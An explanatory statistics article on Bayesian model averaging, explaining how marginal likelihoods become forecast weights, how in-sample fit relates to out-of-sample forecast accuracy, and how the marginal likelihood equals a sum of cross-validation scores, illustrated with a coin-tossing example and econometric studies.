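# Bayesian model weights, in-sample fit and forecast accuracy

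## How do marginal likelihoods become forecast weights?

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method that combines the forecasts of several models in a weighted average, with weights calculated using Bayes' theorem. *On the Quantification of Model Uncertainty* (Kaplan, 2021) lists uses in economics, political science, weather forecasting and the analysis of gene expression. According to *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019), Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch developed the underlying idea in papers from 1919 onwards, as a way to spread prior belief over competing hypotheses. The method became popular with statisticians in the 1990s, and Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) wrote the standard tutorial. In its examples, BMA improved predictions of data not used to fit the models.

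The case for averaging is that relying on a single model hides the uncertainty about which model to choose. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describes a study in which Durlauf and colleagues used 20 models to estimate how many lives each execution saves by deterring murder. The estimates ranged from 20.9 lives saved to 63.6 lives lost per execution, so reporting only one model's estimate would have hidden most of the uncertainty.

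The weights used to average models can follow correctly from Bayes' theorem and still differ greatly from the weights that would forecast best. A common explanation, that Bayesian weights reward a model's fit to past data and neglect its ability to forecast, is at best partly true, as the components of a weight show.

### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

A model, in this setting, is a family of probability distributions for the data with one or more unknown parameters, written θ. For a coin the parameter is its bias, the probability that it lands heads. Before seeing any data the analyst states a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The data y then turn the prior into a posterior, the distribution that expresses what the analyst should believe about θ afterwards. For a model M, Bayes' theorem gives

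p(θ | y, M) = p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) / p(y | M).

The term p(y | θ, M), read as a function of θ, is the likelihood: the probability of the data if θ were the true value. To forecast a new observation ỹ, the analyst averages over all values of θ in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(ỹ | y, M) = ∫ p(ỹ | y, θ, M) p(θ | y, M) dθ.

This is the model's predictive distribution, its probability forecast for new data after it has learned from the old.

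Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. In model A the coin is fair, so there is no free parameter to estimate, and the forecast probability of heads on the next toss stays at 0.5. In model B the probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. After the ten tosses, B's posterior peaks at 0.7 and has a mean of 8/12, so B's forecast probability of heads is 0.667. This is slightly below the observed 0.7 because the uniform prior has the same effect as two extra tosses, one head and one tail.

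### From marginal likelihood to weight

The denominator in Bayes' theorem has not yet done any work. For someone who only wants to estimate θ it is a constant that makes the posterior add up to one. For comparing models it is the central quantity:

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

The marginal likelihood, also called the evidence or the integrated likelihood, is the probability a model gives to the observed data, averaged over its prior on the parameters. Because the average is over the prior and not the posterior, parameter values that fit the data very badly still count in proportion to their prior probability.

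For the coin both marginal likelihoods have exact values. Under A, any particular sequence of ten tosses has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. Under B, a sequence with seven heads and three tails has probability

∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 7! 3! / 11! = 1/1320.

The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Here it is 1320/1024, about 1.29 in favour of A. Multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds, the ratio of the probabilities the analyst gave the two models at the start, yields the posterior odds. With K models in play the same calculation gives each of them a posterior probability,

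p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ),

and these probabilities are the BMA weights. The BMA forecast is then

p(ỹ | y) = Σₖ p(ỹ | y, Mₖ) p(Mₖ | y).

If the analyst starts with equal belief in A and B, the weights are 0.563 for A and 0.437 for B. The forecast probability of heads is 0.563 × 0.5 + 0.437 × 0.667, or 0.573.

Real applications differ mainly in scale. Kaplan gives an example with 19 candidate predictors of 15-year-olds' reading scores. Each predictor can be included or left out, so there are 524,288 possible regression models. The most probable model had a weight of 0.35 and the next 0.20, so an analyst who used only the top model would have relied on one with about a one-in-three posterior probability.

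### Scoring the forecasts

Judging the forecast of 0.573 requires a measure of quality. The usual one in this literature is the log score, the logarithm of the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the density) that the forecast gave to what happened. Higher is better, though Steel and Kaplan both reverse the sign so that lower is better. If the eleventh toss comes up heads, A scores log 0.5 = −0.69, B scores −0.41 and the BMA forecast scores −0.56. If it comes up tails, the scores are −0.69, −1.10 and −0.85. The log score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

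Single tosses are noisy, so theory works with expected scores. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the expected loss in log score from forecasting with a given distribution q instead of the true distribution p:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(ỹ) log [p(ỹ) / q(ỹ)].

(For continuous outcomes an integral replaces the sum.) It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For the coin, the loss per toss would be as follows.

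| True probability of heads | Model A (forecast 0.500) | Model B (forecast 0.667) | BMA (forecast 0.573) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.011 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.003 | 0.034 |

Predictive skill means performance of this kind, on data not used to estimate the model. In-sample fit is how well a model describes the data used to estimate it. The usual measure of in-sample fit is the maximised likelihood, which is the likelihood at the best-fitting value of θ. For B that value is 0.7, and the maximised likelihood is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or 0.00222, about 2.3 times the 1/1024 of model A. B could not have fitted worse than A, because a fair coin is one of the cases B allows. If the weights measured only in-sample fit, they would favour B by 2.3 to 1, but B has the smaller weight.

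A linear pool is a forecast made by averaging the models' predictive distributions with fixed non-negative weights that sum to one. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) studies such pools under the log score. At any given time, the BMA forecast has this form, but a forecaster can choose the weights by another rule, such as stacking, which maximises the pool's score on held-out data. BMA computes each model's marginal likelihood from that model and the data alone, and the other candidates enter only when the weights are scaled to sum to one. It does not compare different weights to find the combination that forecasts best.

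### Why the better-fitting model lost

The comparison is simpler if we ignore the order of the tosses and count heads. B spreads its probability evenly over all eleven possible counts, from 0 to 10, so each gets only 1/11, or 0.091. A gives more probability to counts near five, and seven heads still has probability 0.117. Eight heads would have reversed the result, since A gives that count only 0.044.

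There is a standard way to put a number on that price. Suppose the posterior has a single sharp peak. The integral that defines the marginal likelihood is then roughly the height of the peak times its width. The height is the maximised likelihood times the prior density at that point, and for a flat prior the density is one divided by the prior's width. So

marginal likelihood ≈ maximised likelihood × (posterior width / prior width).

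The ratio in brackets is called the Occam factor, after the maxim of preferring the simpler of two adequate explanations. Mattei credits the name to Gull and much of the interpretation to the physicist David MacKay. For a bell-shaped peak, the appropriate width is √(2π), about 2.5, times the standard deviation. In the coin example the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.145, so the peak's width is 0.36, and the prior's width is 1. The approximation gives B a marginal likelihood of 1/1238, which is reasonably close to the exact 1/1320 for ten tosses. The exact ratio of B's marginal likelihood to its maximised likelihood is 0.34. Multiplying B's 2.28-fold advantage in fit by 0.34 gives B 0.78 times A's marginal likelihood, which is the reciprocal of the Bayes factor of 1.29.

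With several parameters the widths become a matrix, and the same argument goes by the name of the Laplace approximation:

log p(y | M) ≈ log p(y | θ̂, M) + log p(θ̂ | M) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H.

Here θ̂ is the best-fitting value, d is the number of free parameters, and H is the matrix that measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around θ̂. The first term is in-sample fit, and the remaining terms add up to the logarithm of the Occam factor. Because that factor includes the prior, a wider prior can lower a model's weight even when its forecasts barely change.

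As the number of observations n grows, the curvature grows in proportion to it, and ½ log det H behaves like (d/2) log n. Dropping every term that does not grow with n leaves

log p(y | M) ≈ log p(y | θ̂, M) − (d/2) log n.

Multiplying the right-hand side by −2 gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz derived in 1978 and which many analysts use to avoid computing the integral. The BIC is convenient because it leaves out the prior, but this omission causes an error in the log marginal likelihood. The error stays bounded as the data accumulate but generally doesn't disappear. Mattei notes that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under one particular prior, which carries about as much information as a single observation. The approximation also requires a well-behaved peak, so it breaks down for mixture models and neural networks, where many parameter values can describe the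 same distribution.

For the ten tosses, BIC replaces B's factor of 0.34 with 1/√10, or 0.32, which raises A's weight from 0.56 to 0.58. With more data the fit term dominates, because differences in fit between models can grow in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of n. If the coin had landed heads 70 times in 100, B's maximised likelihood would have been about 3,700 times A's, its Occam factor would have fallen only to 0.11, and its weight would have been 427 times A's.

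### What the optimality claim covers

The argument for using these weights in forecasting rests on a theorem that people often quote without its condition. The theorem assumes that a model is drawn at random from the prior over models, then a parameter value from that model's prior, then all the data, past and future, from the resulting distribution. Under this assumption, the BMA forecast p is the probability distribution of the next observation given the past ones. Any other forecast q made from the same past data has an expected log score that is lower by KL(p, q). This Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so no other forecast has a higher expected log score than BMA. For the coin, under the same assumption, relying on A alone would lower the expected log score by 0.011 per toss, and relying on B alone would lower it by 0.019.

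BMA is therefore optimal on average over the stated priors, when these include the process that generated the data. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) write in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that the method is optimal "if the prior is correct". Steel reports Madigan and Raftery's result that BMA predicts at least as well as any single model by the log score, and adds the same condition in a footnote. For point forecasts, Min and Zellner showed that BMA minimises expected squared error, again provided that the model that generated the data is among the candidates.

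Kaplan writes that BMA is known to predict better out of sample than any single candidate, as measured by the log score, and stresses throughout the article that BMA assumes the true model is in the set. Even with that assumption, the claim is a little too strong. If the coin in the earlier example is fair, then A is true and in the set, and it beats the BMA forecast. The theorem is about the average over all the coins the priors describe, so it doesn't rule this out.

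Steel quotes a reply to this from Edward George, who argues that it is no use comparing BMA with the correct model when nobody knows which model that is, because picking it with certainty is "an unavailable procedure". That seems right, but the forecaster still depends on the priors to describe the cases that will turn up. Equal prior probabilities for A and B are ideal for a drawer in which half the coins are fair and the rest have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, but it is hard to think of a real drawer like that.

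### Three settings

How far the theorem applies depends on whether any candidate model generated the data. Statisticians distinguish three cases, using a scheme that goes back to Bernardo and Smith and that Yao and colleagues define as follows. In the M-closed setting, the true model is one of the candidates, but the analyst does not know which. In the M-complete setting, the true model is not on the list. The analyst can work with it, at least in principle, but uses the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. In the M-open setting, the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

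If a coin has a fixed bias and its tosses are independent, the setting is M-closed for A and B, because B covers every bias. Now suppose a machine tosses the coin and its spring slowly weakens. The setting is M-complete if an engineer has the equation for the spring but reports A and B because the client can follow them. It is M-open if everyone agrees that successive tosses influence one another but nobody can say how. Some authors, including Steel, use only two categories and call a setting M-open whenever no candidate generated the data. A plainer name for this is "no-true-model setting".

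Kaplan and Steel disagree about whether BMA makes sense when none of the candidate models is true (the M-open setting). Kaplan holds that it does not, because a prior over the models expresses a belief about which of them is true, and the analyst believes that none is. Steel does not see this as a problem, and reads the prior as a belief about which models would be "useful proxies for" the real process. Mattei similarly reads a posterior probability as the probability that a model is the most useful in the family, but warns that a value close to one may only mean that the model is less useless than the others. This reading gives the prior a sensible meaning, but the optimality theorem still does not apply, because its proof assumes that the data come from one of the candidates. Steel himself considers the M-open setting the more realistic one for economics.

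## Why can a good fit to past data go with poor forecasts?

As in the coin example, an extra free parameter never lowers a model's maximised likelihood, even when the parameter is irrelevant to the process that produced the data. Any resulting gain in fit tends to become a loss on new data, and Peter Hansen (2010) calculated the size of this loss in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*. His result concerns the maximised likelihood and does not carry over directly to the marginal likelihood, which already includes a penalty for flexibility.

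### One parameter and two samples

The simplest case has n observations y₁, …, yₙ from a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a variance of 1. A second sample of the same size, ỹ₁, …, ỹₙ, comes independently from the same distribution. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean is ȳ, the average of the first sample. Twice the log-likelihood of any proposed mean m is a constant minus Σ(yᵢ − m)², so the gain in fit from using ȳ instead of the true mean is

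Σ(yᵢ − μ)² − Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = n(ȳ − μ)² = Z₁².

Here Z₁ = √n(ȳ − μ), which is a standard normal variable. The gain is never negative, and its average is 1.

On the second sample the forecaster keeps the same estimate, ȳ, and the same comparison gives

Σ(ỹᵢ − μ)² − Σ(ỹᵢ − ȳ)² = 2(ȳ − μ)Σ(ỹᵢ − μ) − n(ȳ − μ)² = 2Z₁Z₂ − Z₁².

Z₂ = Σ(ỹᵢ − μ)/√n is also standard normal, and it is independent of Z₁ because it depends only on the second sample. Given the first sample, Z₁ is fixed and 2Z₁Z₂ has mean zero, which leaves −Z₁². The expected out-of-sample loss therefore equals the in-sample gain.

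Suppose the true mean is 0 and 100 observations have an average of 0.15. Then Z₁ is 1.5, and the estimate fits this first sample better than the true mean does by 2.25. On the next 100 observations, the estimate fits worse by 2.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so it still has about a 23% chance of fitting better than the true mean. The reversal happens because the noise in the first sample caused the error in ȳ, so the error helps to fit that noise. The second sample has different noise, which the error doesn't help to fit on average.

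### The part of fit that is real

Hansen summarizes this in the abstract by saying that good in-sample fit "translates into poor out-of-sample fit". A good fit alone is still no reason to distrust a model. The derivation measures the gain in fit against the true mean, so that gain is due entirely to chance. In practice, models are compared with each other, and part of the difference in fit can be genuine.

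Compared with a rival model that fixes the mean at 0, estimating the mean has an expected advantage of nμ² + 1 in the first sample and nμ² − 1 in the second. The term nμ² is the real difference between the models and grows with the amount of data, while the part due to chance stays at 1 and changes sign between the samples. If μ is 0.5 and n is 100, the expected advantages are 26 and 24, so the model that fits better also forecasts better. If μ is 0.05, they are 1.25 and −0.75, so estimating the mean gives a better fit but worse forecasts on average. The rival model is false, but the true mean is so close to 0 that estimating it from 100 observations adds more error than fixing it at 0. The two models forecast equally well on average when the mean is 1/√n, which is 0.1 here.

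If a coin is fair, twice the difference between the two models' maximised log-likelihoods is about 1 on average. With 70 heads in 100 tosses it is 16.5, so nearly all of that advantage must be real. With 7 heads in 10 tosses it is 1.6, which could easily arise by chance.

### Akaike's correction

With d free parameters instead of one, Z₁² becomes a sum of d squared standard normals. The average gain in sample and the average loss on an equally large new sample are then both d. Hansen shows that this holds in large samples for any well-behaved likelihood, provided the model is correctly specified. Estimating d parameters from n observations worsens the log score by about d/(2n) per forecast, or 0.05 with ten parameters and 100 observations.

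The average gap between the two samples is 2d. In the 1970s Hirotugu Akaike used this gap to correct the maximised likelihood, and the result, usually written with the sign reversed so that lower is better, is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2d − 2 log p(y | θ̂, M).

The AIC estimates how well the fitted model would score on a fresh sample. On the same scale, the BIC's penalty is d log n, which is larger than the AIC's 2d with eight or more observations. For the ten coin tosses, B's advantage in fit is 1.6, less than its AIC penalty of 2, so the AIC is slightly better for the fair coin.

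The AIC corrects the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample fit only on average. In any one sample, the part of the fit due to chance may be much larger than d, and the same chance variation lowers the expected score on new data. Hansen's formulas imply a correlation of −0.58 between the in-sample gain and the out-of-sample result, whatever the number of parameters.

Adding lags to a model can improve its fit to the data used to estimate it but worsen its fit to other data. Hansen used monthly data on five US interest rates from 1960 to 2008 and models that predict each rate from the past values of all five, going back between one and 12 months. Hansen estimated one set of parameters from the odd months and another from the even months, then tested each set on the other half. Because the two halves are interleaved, a change in the economy is unlikely to explain any difference between them.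 In the simplest version of the model, going from two lags to 12 raised the maximised log-likelihood of the odd months from 2,910 to 3,218. With parameters from the even months, the same change lowered the log-likelihood of the odd months from 2,852 to 2,695.

The models chosen by AIC had ten lags in both halves and scored more than 150 log units below the best available model out of sample. Those chosen by BIC had one or two lags and scored within 65 units of the best. This is only one dataset, but here BIC, which approximates the marginal likelihood, led to better forecasts than AIC, which was designed for forecasting.

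### The winner's curse

Comparing many models makes the problem worse. The model with the best fit is likely to owe part of that fit to luck, and that part will reverse in its forecasts. Hansen calls this a winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins by overestimating the prize.

In Hansen's illustration, an analyst fits up to 20 regressions, each with a single predictor unrelated to the outcome. With no predictor, the squared forecast errors on new data would total 100 on average. A regression chosen in advance has an expected total of 101, which the AIC estimates correctly. But when the analyst picks the regression with the best AIC out of 20, the estimate averages 97.15 and the actual total averages 104.94. The predictor appears to reduce the total by almost 3 but increases it by about 5. Picking a regression at random would give better forecasts, and picking the one with the worst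 AIC would give the best of the three, with a total of 100.00.

The BIC would lead to the same choice, since all 20 regressions have the same number of parameters and so the same penalty. But the perverse ranking depends on the candidates being equally good. If one predictor had a strong real effect, it would usually fit best and be the right choice.

This gives an argument for averaging forecasts that does not depend on Bayes' theorem. If the analyst averages the 20 useless forecasts with equal weights, the expected total error is 100.05, because each estimate's error is divided by 20 and the errors are independent. Equal weights would also cut a useful predictor's contribution to a twentieth, and Hansen notes that combining models can sacrifice real quality in this way. Averaging helps most when there are many candidates and they are about equally good.

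Hansen also tried this on US economic data. Hansen started with a simple regression for forecasting a series one year ahead, added whichever of 260 candidate predictors most improved the fit between 1960 and 1994, and then tested the larger model on later data. The fit improved for all nine series reported in detail, but the forecasts got worse for seven of them. For unemployment, the mean squared error fell from 1.02 to 0.55 in sample but rose from 0.26 to 0.56 out of sample. For long-term bond yields, the error fell in both periods.

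### Predicting the stock market

The best-known evidence of this kind in economics concerns the equity premium, the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. By the early 2000s many economists believed that ratios such as dividends to prices could predict it. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined the proposed predictors with data up to 2005. They forecast each year's premium with a regression estimated only on earlier data, then compared the error with that of using the historical average as the forecast.

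They report the results as R². In sample, this is the share of the variation that the regression accounts for. Out of sample, it is the proportional reduction in mean squared error compared with the historical average, so a negative value means that the average did better. Both versions include an adjustment for the number of parameters. Twelve of the single predictors were not statistically significant even in sample. The other four had these results in annual data:

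| Predictor | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book value relative to market value | 3.20% | −1.72% | −29.31% |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.63% | −1.77% | −18.02% |
| Net share issues relative to market value | 8.15% | −5.07% | −8.63% |
| Share issues as a fraction of all issues | 9.15% | 2.04% | −15.33% |

A "kitchen sink" regression on the predictors together fitted better than any of these, with an in-sample R² of 13.81%. But its out-of-sample R² was −139.03%, and its typical forecast error was 5.97 percentage points a year larger than that of the historical average.

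Overfitting is the obvious explanation for the kitchen-sink model's poor forecasts, since the first ones relied on more than a dozen coefficients estimated from about 20 annual observations. It does not explain the last column of the table, where the book-to-market forecasts did much worse than overfitting would predict. Estimating one slope from 55 years of data should add only about 2% to the mean squared error. Welch and Goyal concluded that most of the models were unstable or spurious. Spurious models result from a winner's curse across the literature, because many researchers try predictors and journals publish the ones that work. Instability means that the relationship itself changed, which is a separate problem from overfitting.

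Welch and Goyal also tested a strategy that each year chose the combination of predictors with the smallest forecast errors up to then. Although this strategy used past forecasts rather than in-sample fit, its out-of-sample R² was still −22.50%.

Simple restrictions helped a little. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson had suggested replacing negative forecasts of the premium with zero, arguing that no sensible investor would forecast a negative premium. In monthly data, Welch and Goyal found that this rule raised the out-of-sample R² of the dividend-price ratio from −0.30% to 0.17%, but most models that had failed without restrictions still failed with them.

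*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tested 29 variables from 26 later papers, using data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the variables were no longer significant in sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out of sample. A few did reasonably well both in and out of sample. An earlier version with data to 2020, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov), lists one such success, a measure of company accruals, the part of reported earnings that is not cash. In one set of annual regressions, it had an R² of 12.82% in sample and 16.68% out of sample. Another variable, from a 2013 paper by Kelly and Pruitt, was highly significant in sample with an R² of 3.79%, but its out-of-sample R² was −2.21%.

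### What it costs to hold data out

Several econometricians have argued against ignoring in-sample results and judging models only on data held back from estimation, because holding data back leaves less for estimating the models.

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, studied tests of whether a predictor has any relationship with the outcome. They found that in-sample and out-of-sample tests give false alarms equally often if the analyst uses the right critical values, the thresholds for calling a result significant. In-sample tests already allow for the improvement in fit from adding a useless variable. The tests differ in power, the probability of detecting a relationship that exists. In simulations with a single slow-moving predictor, the in-sample tests had more power than all four out-of-sample tests, wherever Inoue and Kilian split the data.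 A predictor that succeeds in sample and fails out of sample may therefore have a real relationship with the outcome that the weaker out-of-sample test missed.

This is a good point about whether a relationship exists, but a forecaster needs to know whether estimating that relationship will improve the forecast. In the earlier example with a true mean of 0.05, a test that rejects a mean of 0 is right, but a forecaster with 100 observations should still use 0. Inoue and Kilian draw the same distinction and say that a false model can be better for forecasting.

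Welch and Goyal had a different answer to the complaint about low power. If the models had failed their out-of-sample tests only for lack of data, the forecasts should have started out bad and improved as data accumulated. Instead, the forecasts were good early and bad later. They regard out-of-sample performance as a check on a model's stability, to be used alongside in-sample significance.

The loss of power has a neat algebraic form. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, considered a standard out-of-sample test of whether adding q predictors to a regression improves its forecasts. A Wald statistic measures how far estimated coefficients are from zero, and for one predictor it is the square of the usual t-statistic. For one-step forecasts with errors of constant variance, they showed that in large samples

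out-of-sample statistic ≈ W(all data) − W(initial data) + q log ρ,

where ρ is the share of the data set aside for the initial estimates. Suppose a predictor has a t-statistic of 3 in the full sample and 2.2 in the first half. The ordinary Wald statistic is 9. The out-of-sample statistic is 9 − 4.84 − 0.69, or about 3.5, because the test subtracts the evidence from the first half. Hansen and Timmermann conclude that conventional tests of the same hypothesis would have greater power.

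Holding data out does not necessarily prevent data mining. Inoue and Kilian point out that a researcher who has seen the out-of-sample results can try another predictor before publishing. Held-out data can also leak into the predictor itself, which is harder to notice. Welch and Goyal's study includes a well-known predictor that combines consumption, wealth and income, using coefficients that its inventors estimated from the full sample. Its out-of-sample R² was 16.78% with those coefficients, but −4.33% with coefficients estimated only from data available at the time.

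Out-of-sample tests are still much harder to fool by trying many models. In a simulation with 50 observations and no real predictors, Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, set a threshold that a single four-predictor regression would pass by luck 5% of the time in sample. Out of sample, an analyst had to search through 4,845 such regressions to have the same 5% chance of a lucky pass. Out-of-sample tests give this protection because estimation error puts larger models at a disadvantage, so the protection weakens if the analyst compensates those models for their size. It also doesn't cover the choice of where to split the data, and trying different split dates can raise the rate of false alarms from a nominal 5% to more than 20%.

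In a 2003 European Central Bank working paper, Inoue and Kilian compared choosing a model by its simulated forecast errors with choosing by information criteria such as the BIC. In a stable environment, and under suitable conditions, the information criteria settle on the best model as the data accumulate, while choosing by simulated forecast errors still sometimes picks models with too many parameters, even with more data. If the environment changes in ways the models leave out, either method can pick a model with larger forecast errors than the best one.

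Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, studied predictors so weak that one cannot tell from the data whether to include them. They compared selection by AIC on the full sample with selection on held-out data. The held-out methods forecast poorly for many predictor strengths when used in the conventional way, but did well when combined with bagging, which repeats the selection and estimation on many random resamples of the data and averages the forecasts. The econometrician Francis Diebold, who had criticised out-of-sample comparisons for wasting data, welcomed the paper for identifying the source of the inefficiency and showing that methods like bagging can remove much of it.

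## Does the marginal likelihood measure fit or forecast skill?

Evidence that in-sample fit misleads forecasters counts against BMA only to the extent that BMA weights measure in-sample fit. Critics including Hubert Wong and Bertrand Clarke hold that the weights reflect a model's fit to the data. Wong, in *Small sample improvement over Bayes prediction under model uncertainty*, tried "mongrel" criteria that combine information from the model with its past predictive performance. In simulated regressions with few observations, these criteria predicted more accurately than the standard Bayesian procedure. Eklund and Karlsson (2007), in *Forecast Combination and Model Averaging Using Predictive Measures*, weight models by a predictive measure of fit instead of the marginal likelihood, and argue that this protects better against in-sample overfitting when the priors are uninformative.

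This reading is partly right. Under the Laplace approximation, the log marginal likelihood is in-sample fit plus the log of the Occam factor, so among models with similar Occam factors, the one that fits best gets the largest weight. But the marginal likelihood also has an exact interpretation in which every observation is out of sample.

### A record of forecasts

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed a "prequential" approach to statistics, short for "predictive sequential", which judges a model by the forecasts it makes one after another, each from earlier data only. Mattei traces the predictive reading of the marginal likelihood back at least to Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. It follows from the chain rule of probability:

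p(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = p(y₁ | M) × p(y₂ | y₁, M) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M).

Each factor is the probability that the model, trained on the observations so far, gave to the next one. In logarithms,

log p(y | M) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, M),

so the log marginal likelihood is the sum of the model's one-step-ahead log scores.

The coin example shows this. Model A forecasts heads with probability 1/2 on every toss. After h heads in m tosses, model B forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(m + 2). Suppose the seven heads and three tails came in the order shown below. The last column is B's total log score so far minus A's.

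| Toss | Outcome | Probability B gave to it | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1/2 | 0.00 |
| 2 | heads | 2/3 | 0.29 |
| 3 | tails | 1/4 | −0.41 |
| 4 | heads | 3/5 | −0.22 |
| 5 | heads | 4/6 | 0.06 |
| 6 | tails | 2/7 | −0.50 |
| 7 | heads | 5/8 | −0.27 |
| 8 | heads | 6/9 | 0.02 |
| 9 | tails | 3/10 | −0.50 |
| 10 | heads | 7/11 | −0.25 |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 1/1320, the same marginal likelihood that the integral gave. The final lead of −0.25 is the log of 1024/1320, so A has the larger weight because its forecasts had the better total score. B's maximised likelihood is not a forecast score, because it uses a bias of 0.7 for every toss, including the first, when nobody could have known that value.

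BMA weights therefore already reflect how well each model predicted past data, which makes Wong's result harder to interpret. The mongrel criteria must have helped by using past performance differently or by measuring it differently.

Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, call goodness of fit "inadequate as a criterion" and require a model to make predictions that could discredit it. A marginal likelihood partly meets this requirement, because bad forecasts lower it. But Clarke and Yao also want the predictions to be accurate to within the model's stated uncertainty. A Bayes factor can't establish that, because it only shows which of two models has the better forecasting record, and both records may be poor.

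### Every way of holding data out

Coin tosses have no natural order for forecasting, but the order changes only B's individual forecasts, not their product. If all seven heads had come first, B would have led A by a factor of 16 at that point, and the three tails would then have reduced B's marginal likelihood to the same 1/1320.

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, used this property to connect the marginal likelihood with cross-validation. In leave-p-out cross-validation, the analyst removes p of the n observations, trains the model on the rest and scores its forecasts of the ones removed. Let S(p) be the average log score per removed observation, over every possible choice of p observations. Their theorem is

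log p(y | M) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n).

The theorem applies to exchangeable data, which means that every ordering of the observations has the same probability under the model. The forecasting records for the n! orderings therefore all have the same total score, and so does their average. The i-th forecast in each record is based on a training set of i − 1 observations. Across the orderings, every training set of that size occurs equally often, and each of the remaining observations comes next equally often. The average score of the i-th forecast is therefore the leave-p-out score with p = n − i + 1, and summing over i gives the theorem.

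The first three tosses above, two heads and a tail, are few enough to check by hand. With all three held out, B has no training data and scores log 1/2, or −0.693, per toss. With two held out, the average score per toss is −0.868, and with one held out it is −0.924. These sum to −2.485, the log of B's marginal likelihood for the three tosses, 1/12. With n observations there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible held-out sets, more than a million for 20 observations, and the marginal likelihood covers them all with a single integral.

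Fong and Holmes also proved that no other score of this kind is coherent. A score is coherent if its total doesn't depend on the order of the observations, or on whether the analyst scores them one at a time or in batches. To compute one of the scores they considered, the analyst takes each parameter value's loss on the next observation, transforms it with a function g, averages the results over the current posterior and takes the logarithm. If the prior puts all its weight on one parameter value, coherence requires g(a + b) = g(a)g(b) for any two losses a and b. Among continuous decreasing functions, only exponentials satisfy this. With two parameter values, the exponential must also match the one that Bayesian updating uses to reweight them. For ordinary Bayesian inference, the total is then the log marginal likelihood.

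An incoherent score, such as squared error, can rank the models differently depending on the order of the tosses, even though the order carries no information about the coin. Suppose the analyst squares the gap between 1 and the probability given to each observed outcome, and adds up the squares, so that lower is better. A's total is 2.50 in any order. B's total is 2.58 in the order shown in the table, which favours A, but 2.49 if all the heads come first, which favours B.

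This is a good reason to prefer the log score when adding up a record of exchangeable data. Neither theorem shows that the model with the best total will forecast best from now on. The cross-validation theorem also doesn't apply to a time series such as monthly inflation, where order matters, although the chain rule still does.

### Forecasts with almost no training data

S(n), where the model has no training data, and S(1), where it has all but one observation, count equally in the sum over all sizes of held-out set. S(n) measures only how well the analyst chose the prior. Fong and Holmes point out that 10% of the terms come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. With 100 observations, the first ten forecasts are trained on between zero and nine observations. The average training set across all 100 forecasts is 49.5 observations, but the forecast the analyst now needs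 will use all 100. In Fong and Holmes's polynomial regression example, a very vague prior made the marginal likelihood highest for a model that was too simple.

Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, derived an equivalent identity. A leave-one-out score uses only the largest training sets, whereas the marginal likelihood also covers every smaller subset of the data. Porta Mana argues that this makes the marginal likelihood preferable to any single cross-validation score, because the analyst usually wants to know how a hypothesis relates to single observations and to collections of every size.

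A contributor to *Cross-validation vs. marginal likelihoods*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, proposes a more practical criterion based on how the model will be used. Averaging over training sizes makes sense for someone who will use the same model on new data of unknown size, anywhere from no observations to n − 1. Someone who will forecast with nearly all the present data should prefer leave-one-out cross-validation. This criterion seems right, and it favors leave-one-out cross-validation for most forecasters, because they keep their data and add to it.

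Large held-out sets can help identify the true model, but that is a different aim from forecasting well. Fong and Holmes cite Jun Shao's 1993 result that, in choosing among linear regressions, leave-one-out cross-validation may fail to settle on the true model even with unlimited data, because it penalises unnecessary parameters too lightly. In that setting, cross-validation finds the true model reliably only if the held-out share approaches 100% as the data grow. An analyst who wants to identify the true model therefore has reason to count forecasts from small training sets. But an unnecessary parameter does little harm to forecasts when there is enough data to estimate it well.

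Early forecasts can still affect the weights after many tosses. Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. B now forecasts heads with probability 501/1002, or 0.5, so A and B give the same forecast for the next toss. Yet A's marginal likelihood is 25 times B's, and with equal prior probabilities A has a weight of 0.96. If 50 of the first 100 tosses were heads, almost two thirds of the difference in log score comes from those 100 tosses. B's early forecasts were less accurate because they relied on only a few tosses to estimate the probability of heads, and their scores still count toward the total.

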